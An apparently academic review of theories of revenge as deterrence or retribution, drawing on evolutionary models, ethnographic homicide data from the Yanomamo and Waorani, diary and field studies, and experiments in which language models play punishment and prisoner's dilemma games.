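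Wiegman explains the attacks with a model called the war of attrition. Two animals compete for something worth 10 to each of them. Both lose a little for every moment the contest lasts, and whoever holds out longer wins. No fixed limit on losses is stable, because an animal with a slightly higher limit than everyone else would win every time. The stable strategy is to choose a limit at random, with an average of 10. The contest ends as soon as one animal gives up, so each loses 5 on average. Each also wins half the time, which is worth 5 on average and cancels the loss.

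Both would do better to toss a coin, which would give each an average of 5 without a fight. Animals can use ownership instead of a coin toss. The one that arrived first keeps the resource, and the other leaves. If each is the owner half the time, each averages 5.

The rule needs enforcement. If owners gave way whenever they were challenged, an animal that ignored the rule would win every contest and average 10. If owners instead fight challengers, choosing a limit at random as before, the rule-breaker still gets 10 when it is the owner but gains nothing on average when it challenges an owner. It then averages 5, which is no better than the animals that follow the rule.

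Owners therefore need to fight challengers without checking whether each fight is worthwhile. If owners had to learn from rewards to fight back, rule-breakers would profit until the owners had learned. On average, owners are also willing to fight until they have lost as much as the resource is worth. Wiegman sees this as the most primitive form of retaliation in proportion to what someone took.

He denies that this fighting evolved to protect the individual owner. The opposite rule, in which owners give way to newcomers, would also settle contests, and newcomers would then have to fight owners who refused to leave. Under either rule, the fighting enforces the rule and keeps rival strategies from spreading. It could be called deterrence in a loose sense, since it makes breaking the rule unprofitable, but it works through reproduction over generations and doesn't require any rule-breaker to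 understand or learn anything.

Crockett and colleagues observe that in most evolutionary models, punishment leaves uncooperative individuals with fewer offspring rather than reforming them, so the targets don't need to know that anyone has punished them. A motive that evolved this way could easily lead people to punish even when the punishment is hidden from its target, as it was in the experiments.

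Wiegman's theory also fits anger that has little to do with how people value each other. Infants get angry when a reward they have come to expect stops, and adults get angry at vending machines. In his view, thwarted expectations trigger the motive, and human expectations are complicated because people can reason about intentions and social norms. If so, insults anger people because they expected better treatment.

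### How far the replies succeed

McCullough and colleagues had replied to other critics before Wiegman wrote, and parts of their reply also apply to him, including the point that an adaptation can misfire. Farmers and ranchers had eradicated wolves from Colorado by the 1930s, but the yellow-bellied marmots there still stop feeding and hide when they see a life-sized picture of a wolf. Hiding from wolves gains them nothing now, but that is no reason to doubt that the behavior evolved to protect them from predators.

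The caged rats may be a similar case. In the wild, a beaten intruder can run away, and one that stays has not been deterred. A simple rule such as "attack until he is gone" would then deter intruders well enough without any record-keeping, and would produce pointless attacks only where an experimenter had blocked the exit. If the rats follow such a rule, the hour of attacks is much weaker evidence against deterrence.

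McCullough and colleagues also point to animals of many kinds that deter others by retaliating, although biologists disagree about how often this happens. Wiegman accepts that a rat could deter a rival without distinguishing deliberate harm from accidents. So even if the motive began as something simple, as he argues, it may have been a simple deterrent. His argument is stronger against the claim that revenge depends on estimating how others value us.

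Another of their replies to Wiegman is weaker. Besides asking why harm makes people angry, they point out that neural wiring uses resources, so the wiring behind retaliation must have had some benefit for natural selection to favour it. Wiegman can answer that retaliation enforced the rules that kept contests short.

The theories should differ most clearly in how people respond to accidents. Crockett's participants punished trustees less when a computer had made the selfish-looking transfers, as the deterrence account predicts. Wiegman can reply that people expect less of a computer than of a person they have trusted, but he would need to measure those expectations separately. Otherwise, his theory could fit any result.

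He also allows that evolution may later have adapted the motive for deterrence. Deterrence could then explain why people punish more when the offender will find out, while the wish to hurt the offender even in secret would be left over from something older.

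## Records of revenge outside the laboratory

People in the experiments so far risked little more than some money or a moment's comfort, but real avengers and their targets can lose far more. According to research that McCullough and colleagues cite, the desire for revenge plays a part in 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide, and in 8 to 45 percent in particular societies. Researchers can't assign people to a feud at random, so they have to compare disputes that happened to have witnesses with disputes that didn't, or places that have courts with places that don't, and assume that nothing else differs.

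### Arguments in front of a third person

According to McCullough and colleagues, Felson's *Impression management and the escalation of aggression and violence* (1982) found that an argument between two men on the street is twice as likely to turn violent when a third person is present. The disputes probably came from the same interviews used in *Self Reports of Violence*, which compared former mental patients, former offenders and the general population. In those interviews, participants reported how often they had been aggressive in the past year and whether they could recall any serious disputes.

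If so, each account came from someone involved in the dispute, who may have remembered a fight better because others talked about it afterwards, or forgotten an argument in which he backed down in front of his friends.

On the deterrence account, a man who accepts an insult in public invites more of them, so he has a stronger reason to fight when others are watching. But drinking could also produce the doubling, even if onlookers had no effect. Suppose that 40 percent of drunken arguments and 10 percent of sober ones turn violent, whether or not anyone is watching. If 80 percent of arguments in company are drunken but only 20 percent of private ones are, then 34 percent of arguments in company will turn violent, compared with 16 percent of private ones.

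Onlookers may also pull the men apart, egg them on or join in. *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists* (2022), an analysis of video recordings, notes that third parties often intervene in public conflicts and that how aggressively they do so affects what happens next. Its title indicates that the antagonists' aggression also affects how aggressive third parties are, so a bystander's aggression may be a result of the escalation rather than its cause.

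A better test of the deterrence account would compare onlookers who know the men with onlookers who are passing through, because a reputation for hitting back is almost useless among people the men are unlikely to meet again. If both kinds of onlooker were associated with the same increase in violence, reputation would be a poor explanation for it, unless men respond to any onlooker, whether or not that person knows them, as some punishers in the laboratory seem to.

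### Places without courts or police

If revenge serves to deter, people should need it less where police and courts already discourage wrongdoing. Ericksen and Horton (1992), whose survey McCullough and colleagues describe, coded how 186 societies dealt with someone from another kin group who had killed, injured or insulted a relative. In 90 percent of them, people either took individual or group revenge or had formally outlawed it in favour of adjudication. For most of the rest, the records were missing or contradictory.

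The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence that revenge is universal than it seems, because it includes societies that had banned revenge. A ban suggests that people had been taking revenge, but we can't tell from it how often.

The variation between societies is more useful here. Individuals usually avenged themselves in traditional foraging societies, while kin groups avenged their members in tribal ones, especially those that prized manly honour. Formal adjudication replaced both where outside powers imposed the rule of law, or where people had good resources to pass on to their children and so had more to gain from stability. Broadstreet, an academic blog, describes computer models by Nowak and colleagues (2016) that produced a similar pattern, with cultures of honour emerging more readily when law enforcement was unreliable.

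Retribution could also explain this pattern. If a court punishes the murderer, the victim's family has less left to avenge. Courts also punish avengers, which discourages revenge whatever its motive. To separate the explanations, researchers would need places where the authorities prevent crimes without giving offenders what the victims think they deserve, for example by sending them away unharmed. Revenge should decline there too if its purpose is deterrence, but victims should remain eager for it if its purpose is retribution.

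*Retaliatory Homicide* (Kubrin and Weitzer, 2003) compares neighbourhoods within St. Louis, combining statistics with written accounts of homicides from a sample of 2,161 between 1985 and 1995. Retaliatory killings clustered in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, where poverty and unemployment were high and many children lived apart from a parent. The most affluent neighbourhoods had hardly any. Kubrin and Weitzer attribute the difference to deprivation combined with a local culture that supports violence. They see that culture as partly a response to problematic policing.

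As McCullough and colleagues acknowledge, disadvantaged neighbourhoods may simply have more violence of every kind. Suppose one neighbourhood has 50 homicides, 10 of them retaliatory, and another has 5, one of them retaliatory. The first has ten times as many revenge killings, but revenge accounts for a fifth of the homicides in both. The number of revenge killings also depends on how many killings there are to avenge. To test calibration, researchers would need to compare how often people retaliate after similar attacks in places where they trust the police and places where they don't.

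The sociologist Elijah Anderson proposed that people who don't trust the police live by a "code of the street", using violence to keep the respect of their peers and deter attacks (*Race, Neighborhood Disadvantage, and Retaliatory Homicide*). A study of about 900 adolescent boys, which McCullough and colleagues cite, found that those who endorsed such a code were more violent a year later. This is evidence that the code leads to violence, but the boys may have been wrong to think it would protect them.

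People don't take revenge automatically, even where it is an established custom. The sociologist Roger Gould found in Corsican court records that people seldom avenged a murder, and that when they did, the original incident had typically involved several people acting together. Gould concludes that vengeance was a deliberate sanction against collective aggression and not a cultural reflex. This selectiveness fits deterrence, since a group that attacks together is a continuing threat, but it could also reflect the severity of the wrong, since a group attack is worse than a quarrel between two men.

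People who live with blood revenge don't always prefer it to the alternatives. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon describes a young man of the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest, who went to the territorial capital to train as a nurse. He discovered that the town had police and laws, and urged the governor to provide them for his people so that they could stop fighting wars of revenge. Some of his relatives had killed for revenge, and he was afraid of becoming a target. If he wanted safety, the police were a good substitute for revenge.

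### Everyday offences

Most wrongs are much less serious than murder. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, sent 257 Dutch adults a survey every evening for two weeks. Participants reported whether anyone had done something wrong that day, to them or to someone else, and how they had responded. They completed 2,888 surveys and described 1,468 violations, 901 of which had affected them personally.

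| Response | All daily reports of a violation | When the participant was present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told someone else about it | 44.1% | 45.9% |
| Confronted the offender | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| Avoided the offender | 34.8% | 37.4% |

Participants could choose more than one response. Confronting an offender exposes people to retaliation, while gossip and avoidance are safer but may take longer to change the offender's behaviour. Molho and colleagues therefore predicted that people would confront offenders when they had more to gain or less to fear.

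The results mostly agree with this. Participants with more power than the offender confronted him more often, and those with less power were more likely to gossip about him or avoid him. The worse a violation seemed, the more they gossiped and avoided the offender, but the less they confronted him. (In their discussion, Molho and colleagues state at one point that people were more likely to punish worse offences directly, which contradicts this result.)

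Being the victim made the largest difference. The odds that participants would confront the offender were nearly three times as high if he had wronged them personally. Yet victims and observers reported similar wishes to punish. This need not conflict with the experiments in which witnesses felt little anger on a stranger's behalf, because the diary's observers chose which wrongs to report and could choose ones that had angered them or hurt their friends. How much people want to punish may depend on the wrong itself, while self-interest determines whether they act. If so, their conduct is better calibrated to deter than their feelings are.

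Molho and colleagues measured how much participants valued an offender by asking how much of €10 they would give up so that he could receive €10. This directly estimates the welfare tradeoff ratio from the first section. The more participants valued an offender, the more often they confronted him and the less often they gossiped about him or avoided him. They would probably see the people they valued again, so this looks like the effect of a shared future that the investment-club experiments failed to find. But participants had less desire to punish people they valued, so much of this confrontation was probably not revenge. Someone who tells her husband that he was rude to her mother wants him to behave better, and may not want him to suffer.

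Participants reported only whether they had confronted the offender about his behaviour, so a quiet word and a shove would be recorded the same way. Molho and colleagues didn't measure whether the offender lost anything, and they point out that keeping a diary may have made people notice and respond to more violations than usual. They also recorded how many bystanders were present, for a separate research question. Those counts could be used to test directly whether victims confront offenders more readily in front of others.

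*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment on strangers who observed someone breaking a norm. They could punish the violator by confronting him or by refusing to help him. They were no more likely to do either when the violation was more serious, although participants in laboratory experiments usually punish worse offences more. Fear of counter-punishment grew with the seriousness of the violation.

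That fear could explain why people didn't confront the worst offenders, because it corresponds to a higher *r* in the inequality from the section on models. It explains less well why they didn't withhold help, which is much safer than confronting them. Retribution doesn't explain their helping well either, because a worse offender deserves less help. Perhaps observers didn't care enough about either offence to treat the offenders differently.

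### Whether avengers have more children

An evolutionary explanation of revenge implies that avengers once left more descendants than people who did not retaliate. Chagnon's 1988 article is the most famous attempt to measure this in a living population. He had studied the Yanomamö for 23 years and counted 1,394 people in 12 villages where raiding was common. About 30 percent of deaths among adult men were violent.

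A Yanomamö man who kills has to undergo a purification ritual and becomes known as an *unokai*, as does everyone else who shot an arrow into the victim. Chagnon identified 137 living unokais. The 132 who were 25 or older made up 44 percent of men in that age group. Most unokais had taken part in one killing, but one had taken part in 16. Chagnon compared the unokais' families with those of other men.

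| Age (estimated) | Unokais | Other men | Children per unokai | Children per other man | Wives per unokai | Wives per other man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–24 | 5 | 78 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 58 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 61 | 2.83 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 46 | 6.99 | 4.19 | 2.09 | 1.17 |
| All | 137 | 243 | 4.91 | 1.59 | 1.63 | 0.63 |

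The totals in the last row make the difference look larger than it is, because more than half of the unokais were over 40 and most of the other men were much younger. If the other men had the same age distribution as the unokais, their average would rise from 1.59 children to about 3.0, and the unokais would have about 60 percent more children instead of three times as many. Even 60 percent may be too high, since the oldest group covers several decades and the unokais in it may have been older than the other men in it.

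The headmen in the study were all unokais, and headmen usually have several wives. Whatever made them leaders, such as having many relatives, could have brought them wives without any killing. Chagnon checked one version of this explanation and found that unokais did not come disproportionately from the largest descent groups.

He also considered the possibility that many men die trying to become unokais, so that counting only the survivors overstates the strategy's success. He thought this unlikely because the victims of recent killings were mostly women or young men who had probably never killed anyone. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a young man who dies on his first raid never becomes an unokai and is left out of a count of living killers.

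Even if unokais did have more children, that would not show that revenge deters. Chagnon attributes the difference mainly to their success in finding wives. They took some by force, and families seem to have preferred them when arranging marriages. Selection could therefore favour killing even if it deterred nobody. A more direct test is whether the unokais' families were safer, and Chagnon found that unokais had lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men had.

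He gives two reasons why this comparison could miss a deterrent effect. Many of an unokai's relatives live in other villages, where his reputation can't protect them. And if he does frighten enemies away from his own village, the men there who have never killed are safer too. Comparing whole villages would avoid the second problem. The Yanomamö say that enemies are less likely to attack groups known for retaliating quickly.

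One village's history supports them. In January 1965, raiders killed its headman. His people were so demoralised that they refused to take revenge for about a year and took refuge with neighbouring groups. The men of those groups began seducing and seizing the village's women, correctly predicting that the visitors would not retaliate. The village regained its independence only after it began a series of revenge raids. It was still raiding the headman's killers ten years later, although they had moved almost four days' walk away. The first raids may well have been worth the danger, but it is harder to see what the later ones deterred.

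### The Waorani

In *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (2009), Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues studied the Waorani, another Amazonian people, who may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropology. They interviewed 121 elders about their families and past raids, and reconstructed the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors. According to *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009), a Penn State press release, the sample included dead men as well as living ones, so the researchers could compare whole lifetimes, including those of warriors who had died young.

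The more aggressive warriors had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of the raids, until their enemies killed them in revenge.

Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the spacing of revenge raids may help explain why their result differs from Chagnon's. This makes sense if a killer needs some years of peace to benefit from his reputation. Where raids follow each other quickly, his enemies may attack him or his children before then.

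The two results may also be compatible. Chagnon compared men who had killed with men who hadn't, and most of the killers had killed only once. Beckerman and colleagues compared more aggressive warriors with less aggressive ones. Perhaps showing once that you will retaliate helps, but each further raid adds more danger than reputation. Researchers could test this on Chagnon's data by comparing men who had killed once with men who had killed many times, after allowing for age.

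Raiding could also bring wives for reasons unrelated to fear. A Waorani man who wanted to raid had to persuade others to join him, and alliances beyond his close relatives gave him more possible marriage partners, according to the University of Utah's *War and marriage*. On this explanation, a warrior benefits from the alliances he forms through raiding, and it matters little whether the raid deters his enemies.

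The Waorani are a good example of people who took revenge without having a theory of it, and their language has no term for "revenge killing". Boster, Yost and Peeke, in *Rage, Revenge, and Religion*, describe how Waorani men responded to the death of relatives by attacking their enemies, in a cycle that lasted until recent contact with outsiders.

### What field records add to the games

These records cover situations that experimenters can't ethically create, such as a threat to someone's children or a grudge that lasts ten years, and relationships that began before the offence and continue after it. An experiment in which a student pays 50 cents to punish a stranger can't show whether people still retaliate when doing so may get them killed. The Yanomamö and the Waorani retaliated despite that risk, although some Yanomamö raiders turned back on the way, claiming to be ill or to have stepped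 on a thorn. A few admitted privately to the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon that they had been afraid.

In these records, however, the cues are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. An offender who will be around next year is often also a relative, a colleague or someone with friends nearby, and a neighbourhood without trusted police is usually poor as well. Threats that work also don't appear in homicide files. Historians and anthropologists could address some of these problems by studying regions where courts or police arrived in one district years before the next. If revenge fell in each district soon after they arrived, but not in similar districts still waiting for them, poverty and local culture would be unlikely explanations. Researchers would still have to find out whether the courts had removed the need to deter or had satisfied the wish for justice.

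## Experiments in which language models can punish

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text to produce text. Researchers can have a model play an economic game by describing the rules in a prompt, the text the model responds to, and asking for a decision. They can then change one sentence, such as the one stating the chance of another round, and run the game again thousands of times. The model can start each game with no memory of earlier ones, whereas people remember the versions they have already played.

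These experiments can show whether models punish more when punishment would deter more. They can't reveal anything about natural selection. A model may punish because human writing is full of people who do, or because it can infer from the prompt that punishing would earn it more points.

### Punishing unfairness to a stranger

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used an anonymous one-shot version of the third-party punishment game. One player divided 30 points with a second, keeping between 15 and 20. The third player had 10 points and could accept the division or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. A computer set the price of punishing, from 0 to 9 points. Each participant made 60 decisions, one for every combination of division and price, and met a new pair of players each time.

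Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 model "agents", which came from only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and o3-mini, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1. For each model, they wrote 1,017 prompts, and each prompt told the model to play a person with the age, gender and personality scores of one of the human participants. None of the four models is current, and the newest dates from May 2025.

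All four models punished more than people did. For three of them, the odds of punishing were between 12 and 45 times the human odds. For the fourth, DeepSeek-V3, the printed ratio doesn't match the coefficient beside it. People punished more readily as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high and roughly level.

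A divider who took 16 points gained 1 point over an equal split but lost all 16 if the third player punished him. If he knew this in advance, he would do better to divide equally if the chance of punishment exceeded one in 16. The penalty is therefore far larger than deterrence usually requires, and the third player in this game would never benefit from deterring anyone. The penalty is also hard to explain as what the divider deserved, since someone who takes one point too many presumably deserves less punishment than someone who takes five. But the game offered only one size of punishment, so the models couldn't choose a milder one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models followed something like a fixed rule to punish any unfairness.

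The models also responded less than people did to the price of punishing. In a statistical breakdown of what predicted each decision, price accounted for 31 percent of the total for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the models. GPT-3.5-turbo punished more often when punishing was more expensive, which neither deterrence nor retribution would predict.

In the inequality from the section on models, *c* is the price of punishing, and a punisher who weighs costs against deterrence should be sensitive to it. But punishing cost almost nothing here. For people, the most expensive punishment came to 0.09 yuan, little more than one US cent, and for the models the points bought nothing. We might expect a system with nothing to lose to be only weakly sensitive to the price, so this result is little evidence of what a model would do if punishing used up something it needed for its task.

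The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, produce intermediate text before they answer. They responded more to the price of punishing than the other two models did, and their overall pattern of decisions was closer to the human one. Of the four models, they also showed the strongest link between reported emotion and punishment. After seeing each division, participants rated how they felt from −100 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). With the price held constant, the correlation between this rating and punishing was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, and −0.19 for people. As punishing became more expensive, emotion mattered less in people's decisions but more in those of the reasoning models.

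A second experiment left out the questions about emotion. Comparing the two experiments showed that asking people to report their feelings roughly doubled the odds that they would punish. The increase was larger than in people for GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and about the same for o3-mini.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use emotion-like states to make decisions. They argue that if the link between emotion and punishment were only a pattern in the training text, asking the models to report emotions wouldn't change their decisions. But the training text could also explain the increase in punishment. In human writing, people who say they are outraged often go on to punish, and a model that has just written a strongly negative rating continues from it when it decides. Answering any extra question might also have affected punishment. To check this, the researchers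 had some people solve a maths problem on the same kind of grid, and those people punished less than the ones who reported emotions. They don't report this comparison for the models.

Whatever the explanation, the result counts against the idea that these models calibrate punishment to its consequences. The questions about emotion changed how much the models punished, even though the wrong, the price of punishing and what would happen afterwards stayed the same.

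Telling a model to simulate an emotion can have cruder effects. Tak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. Without any emotional instruction, it nearly always took whichever option paid more on average. When told to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to simulate anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble paid less on average. The researchers also changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction associated with an emotion. This changed its choices less, and they still depended on the payoffs.

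These choices were about risk, not punishment, but the same problem could affect studies of revenge. A model told that it is furious with someone may respond like a caricature of an angry person.

### Why defecting is not the same as punishing

Nobody had wronged the models in the third-party game, so their punishment wasn't revenge. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model can be the victim, and researchers can vary the chance of another round. The game therefore seems well suited to testing the shadow of the future, the effect of expected future interactions on present behavior.

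The difficulty is that a victim in this game can retaliate only by defecting, and defecting is profitable. Suppose, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, that a partner has defected and the victim defects in the next round. If the partner defects again, the victim gets $1 instead of nothing, and the partner gets $1 instead of $5. If the partner has gone back to cooperating, the victim gets $5 instead of $3, and the partner gets nothing instead of $3. "Retaliation" therefore earns the victim $1 or $2 in that round even if it deters nobody, which makes *c* negative in the inequality.

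This makes the effect of a shorter future misleading. A victim has less reason to deter the partner, so purely deterrent punishment should become rarer. But a selfish player also loses the main reason to cooperate, so defection of every kind should become more common. More defection under a shorter future is therefore not evidence of deterrence.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with these payoffs. All but one began with 24 players, two copies each of ten simple programs and two language models. After every phase, copies of the more successful strategies could replace copies of the others. Before each move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, the history of the current match, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the goal of maximising its total score. The table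 covers the two more advanced models in the main tournaments, which newer models have since replaced. "Exploited" means that the model cooperated and its partner defected.

| Model | Chance that the match ends after each round | Cooperated overall | Cooperated after both had cooperated | Cooperated after the partner exploited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% |
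| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 76.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% |

With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is above one-half. That chance was 90 percent in the first tournament, 75 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. Gemini's cooperation collapsed in the third tournament, where the threat could no longer sustain it, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more than before. GPT-4o-mini died out by the third phase of that tournament, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

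The last two columns are more useful than the overall rate because they separate defecting in response to a wrong from defecting regardless. At 10 and 25 percent, Gemini almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation and almost always defected after being exploited. At 75 percent it defected whatever had happened, so its defections were not retaliation. GPT-4o-mini retaliated at about the same rate throughout, although its rate at 75 percent seems to come from only six occasions, and it retaliated on five of them.

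Neither pattern is good evidence of calibrated revenge. Gemini already retaliated nearly 100 percent of the time when the match had a 25 percent chance of ending, so a longer future could hardly increase the rate. Its response to the length of the match shows that it could pursue a goal the researchers had given it, which is different from a tendency to punish in line with deterrence.

The models' responses to exploitation depended more on their opponents than on the chance that the game would end. In another tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, the models played mainly against one another and a program designed to infer its opponent's strategy. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 47 percent of the time after being exploited, three times as often as in the table. Gemini did so 9 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 63 percent.

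Payne and Alloui-Cros also found more forgiveness in a tournament to which they kept adding a player that moved at random. Gemini cooperated after 11 percent of exploitations there, compared with 3.4 percent in the ordinary version. The difference may reflect calibration, since punishing a random player can't change how it plays. Each model saw only the history of its current match, so it could at most have noticed that a particular partner was playing erratically, not that the tournament as a whole had become noisier. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so chance may also explain the difference.

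Payne and Alloui-Cros put more weight on the reasons the models wrote before their moves. In a sample of moves from matches with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated 63 percent of the time when its reasons mentioned how long the match might last and 82 percent of the time when they didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that reasoning about the future shaped the decision. That may be right, but a model that is already going to defect might also mention the end of the match because it is the obvious justification.

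### The same dilemma with human players

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó with six models in place of human subjects. The prompt gave the probability of another round in some games and a fixed number of rounds in others. The researchers matched the two kinds of game by expected length, so a game with a 75 percent chance of continuing was paired with one of four rounds.

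| What players knew about the length | People who cooperated | Models that cooperated (average of six) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| 50% chance after each round | 27% | 38% |
| 75% chance after each round | 38% | 38% |
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% |

People cooperated more as the chance of another round rose. The models' average cooperation barely changed when that chance rose from 50 to 75 percent, although the theory of repeated games predicts the change in that range. Each player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual defection and 100 for exploiting a cooperator, so the threshold is 35/65, or about 54 percent, by the formula in the section on anonymous strangers.

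None of the models behaved much like the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost every time in the games with a stated chance of continuing, even when that chance was zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated in any version. GPT-4o cooperated less when the chance of continuing was 75 percent (37 percent of choices) than when it was 50 percent (48 percent of choices).

The first and fourth rows of the table describe the same game, since a game with no chance of another round lasts exactly one round. People treated the two descriptions alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5 percent of choices when the prompt said there would be one round, and in all of them when the prompt gave a zero chance of continuing. These figures apparently come from only 32 choices per model, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning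 continuation increases cooperation. If so, experiments that vary the chance of future rounds need to separate its effect from that of the wording.

Zheng and colleagues report how often the models cooperated but not how they responded to a partner's defection, so we can learn even less about retaliation from their experiment than from the tournaments. To measure punishment, a game needs a separate option that lowers both the partner's payoff and the punisher's, like the deductions people can buy in the public goods game.

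### Partners who show regret

Human avengers are more satisfied when the offender acknowledges why they punished him. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether any similar signal changes how a model retaliates. In their paper, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners and received a picture of the partner's face after each round.

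Partners with cooperative expressions showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model. Partners with competitive expressions showed joy after exploiting the model and regret after mutual cooperation, as if they had missed a chance. A third group always looked neutral. The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and whether its scripted strategy was generous or extortionate. An extortionate partner often exploited cooperation and cooperated just enough to keep the model trying. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection.

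Three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated in 55 percent of rounds when the partner's facial expressions were cooperative and 44 percent when they were competitive. The second study used three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) that are much more recent than the others in this section, though their makers have since released newer ones. These three cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. The partner's expressions had no significant effect overall, and only Gemini responded to them significantly when each model was analyzed separately.

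Before each new round, the researchers asked the reasoning models how likely the partner was to cooperate, and the partner's facial expressions affected their answers. But the models gave the expressions less weight when they chose their own moves. De Melo and colleagues think this is sensible, since a partner's actions are better evidence than his expression when the two disagree.

Regret matters most with the extortionate partners, because they kept exploiting the model and then looking sorry. The researchers checked which simple rule best described each model's play. Against an extortionate partner with a good or unknown reputation, the best fit was always tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move). This was true of all three models, whether the partner showed regret, joy or no emotion after exploiting them. A rule fitted to a whole game could miss slightly milder retaliation, but there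 is no sign here that regret reduced retaliation much.

In one of these games, Claude's explanation for defecting closely matched the deterrence account. Claude described the partner's regretful face as encouraging, but said it had to carry out its punishment because the partner might otherwise learn that he could defect without consequences. In the same situation, GPT-5.2 said mainly that it wanted to avoid the lowest payoff. Both models defected, which also protected their points, so their choices don't show whether either explanation was the real one. De Melo and colleagues warn that such explanations may be rationalisations.

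The regret in this experiment also differs from acknowledgment, which is a reaction to punishment. The partner looked sorry right after exploiting the model, before the model could respond. If the model retaliated and both players defected, every partner looked neutral. If the model defected while the partner cooperated, every partner with expressions looked angry. So no partner responded to punishment by showing that he understood it.

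The researchers also did not vary regret on its own. Cooperative and competitive partners reacted differently both to exploiting the model and to mutual cooperation, and either difference could have influenced Gemini or the older models. Separating the two effects would require partners who show the same reaction to mutual cooperation and differ only in how they react to exploiting the model.

### When defecting stops paying

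De Melo and colleagues also ran a second game, the "harmony game", to check whether the models understood payoffs. It comes closer to a test of costly punishment than the prisoner's dilemma does. Both players get 8 points if both cooperate, 7 each if only one does, and 3 each if neither does. This assumes that the payoffs are the same for both players, as the models' explanations suggest. A player always earns more by cooperating. If the partner is defecting, a player who defects in return loses 4 points and takes 4 from the partner, which amounts to costly punishment.

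The three reasoning models cooperated in every round of the harmony game, even with extortionate partners, although they had readily retaliated against the same kind of partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where retaliating benefited them. The contrast suggests that much of what looks like punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is self-interest. But the harmony game is not a fair test of revenge. When a partner defected against a cooperating model, each lost only 1 point, so the model had little to avenge.

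The researchers repeated the harmony game with the models' reasoning turned down to a minimum and found one exception. After a partner had defected four times in a row, looking sad after each round, Claude defected too in the fifth. It explained that the partner's sad expressions had not led to any change, and that a round in which both earned only 3 points might persuade him to reconsider.

The defection was a reasonable gamble as deterrence. It lost the model 4 points, and a reformed partner would bring it 1 extra point in each of the 15 remaining rounds. The model would gain on average if defecting raised the partner's chance of cooperating in each of those rounds by more than about 27 percentage points. But this is weak evidence, because it was a single defection in 108 games and the explanation contains a mistake about the payoffs. It treats the low score as a risk of defecting, when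 it is the near-certain result of defecting against a partner who always defects.

The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time in the harmony game. Their explanations suggest confusion more than punishment. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that defecting would guarantee it at least 7 points, but it would have earned 3 if its partner had also defected.

### Last rounds against generous partners

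The models were told when the game would end, so their last moves could not affect how the partner treated them. This table adds up the last-round choices against generous partners across all three reputations. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

| Partner's expressions | People who cooperated | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
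| Cooperative | 71 of 111 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Neutral | 46 of 106 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Competitive | 54 of 112 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

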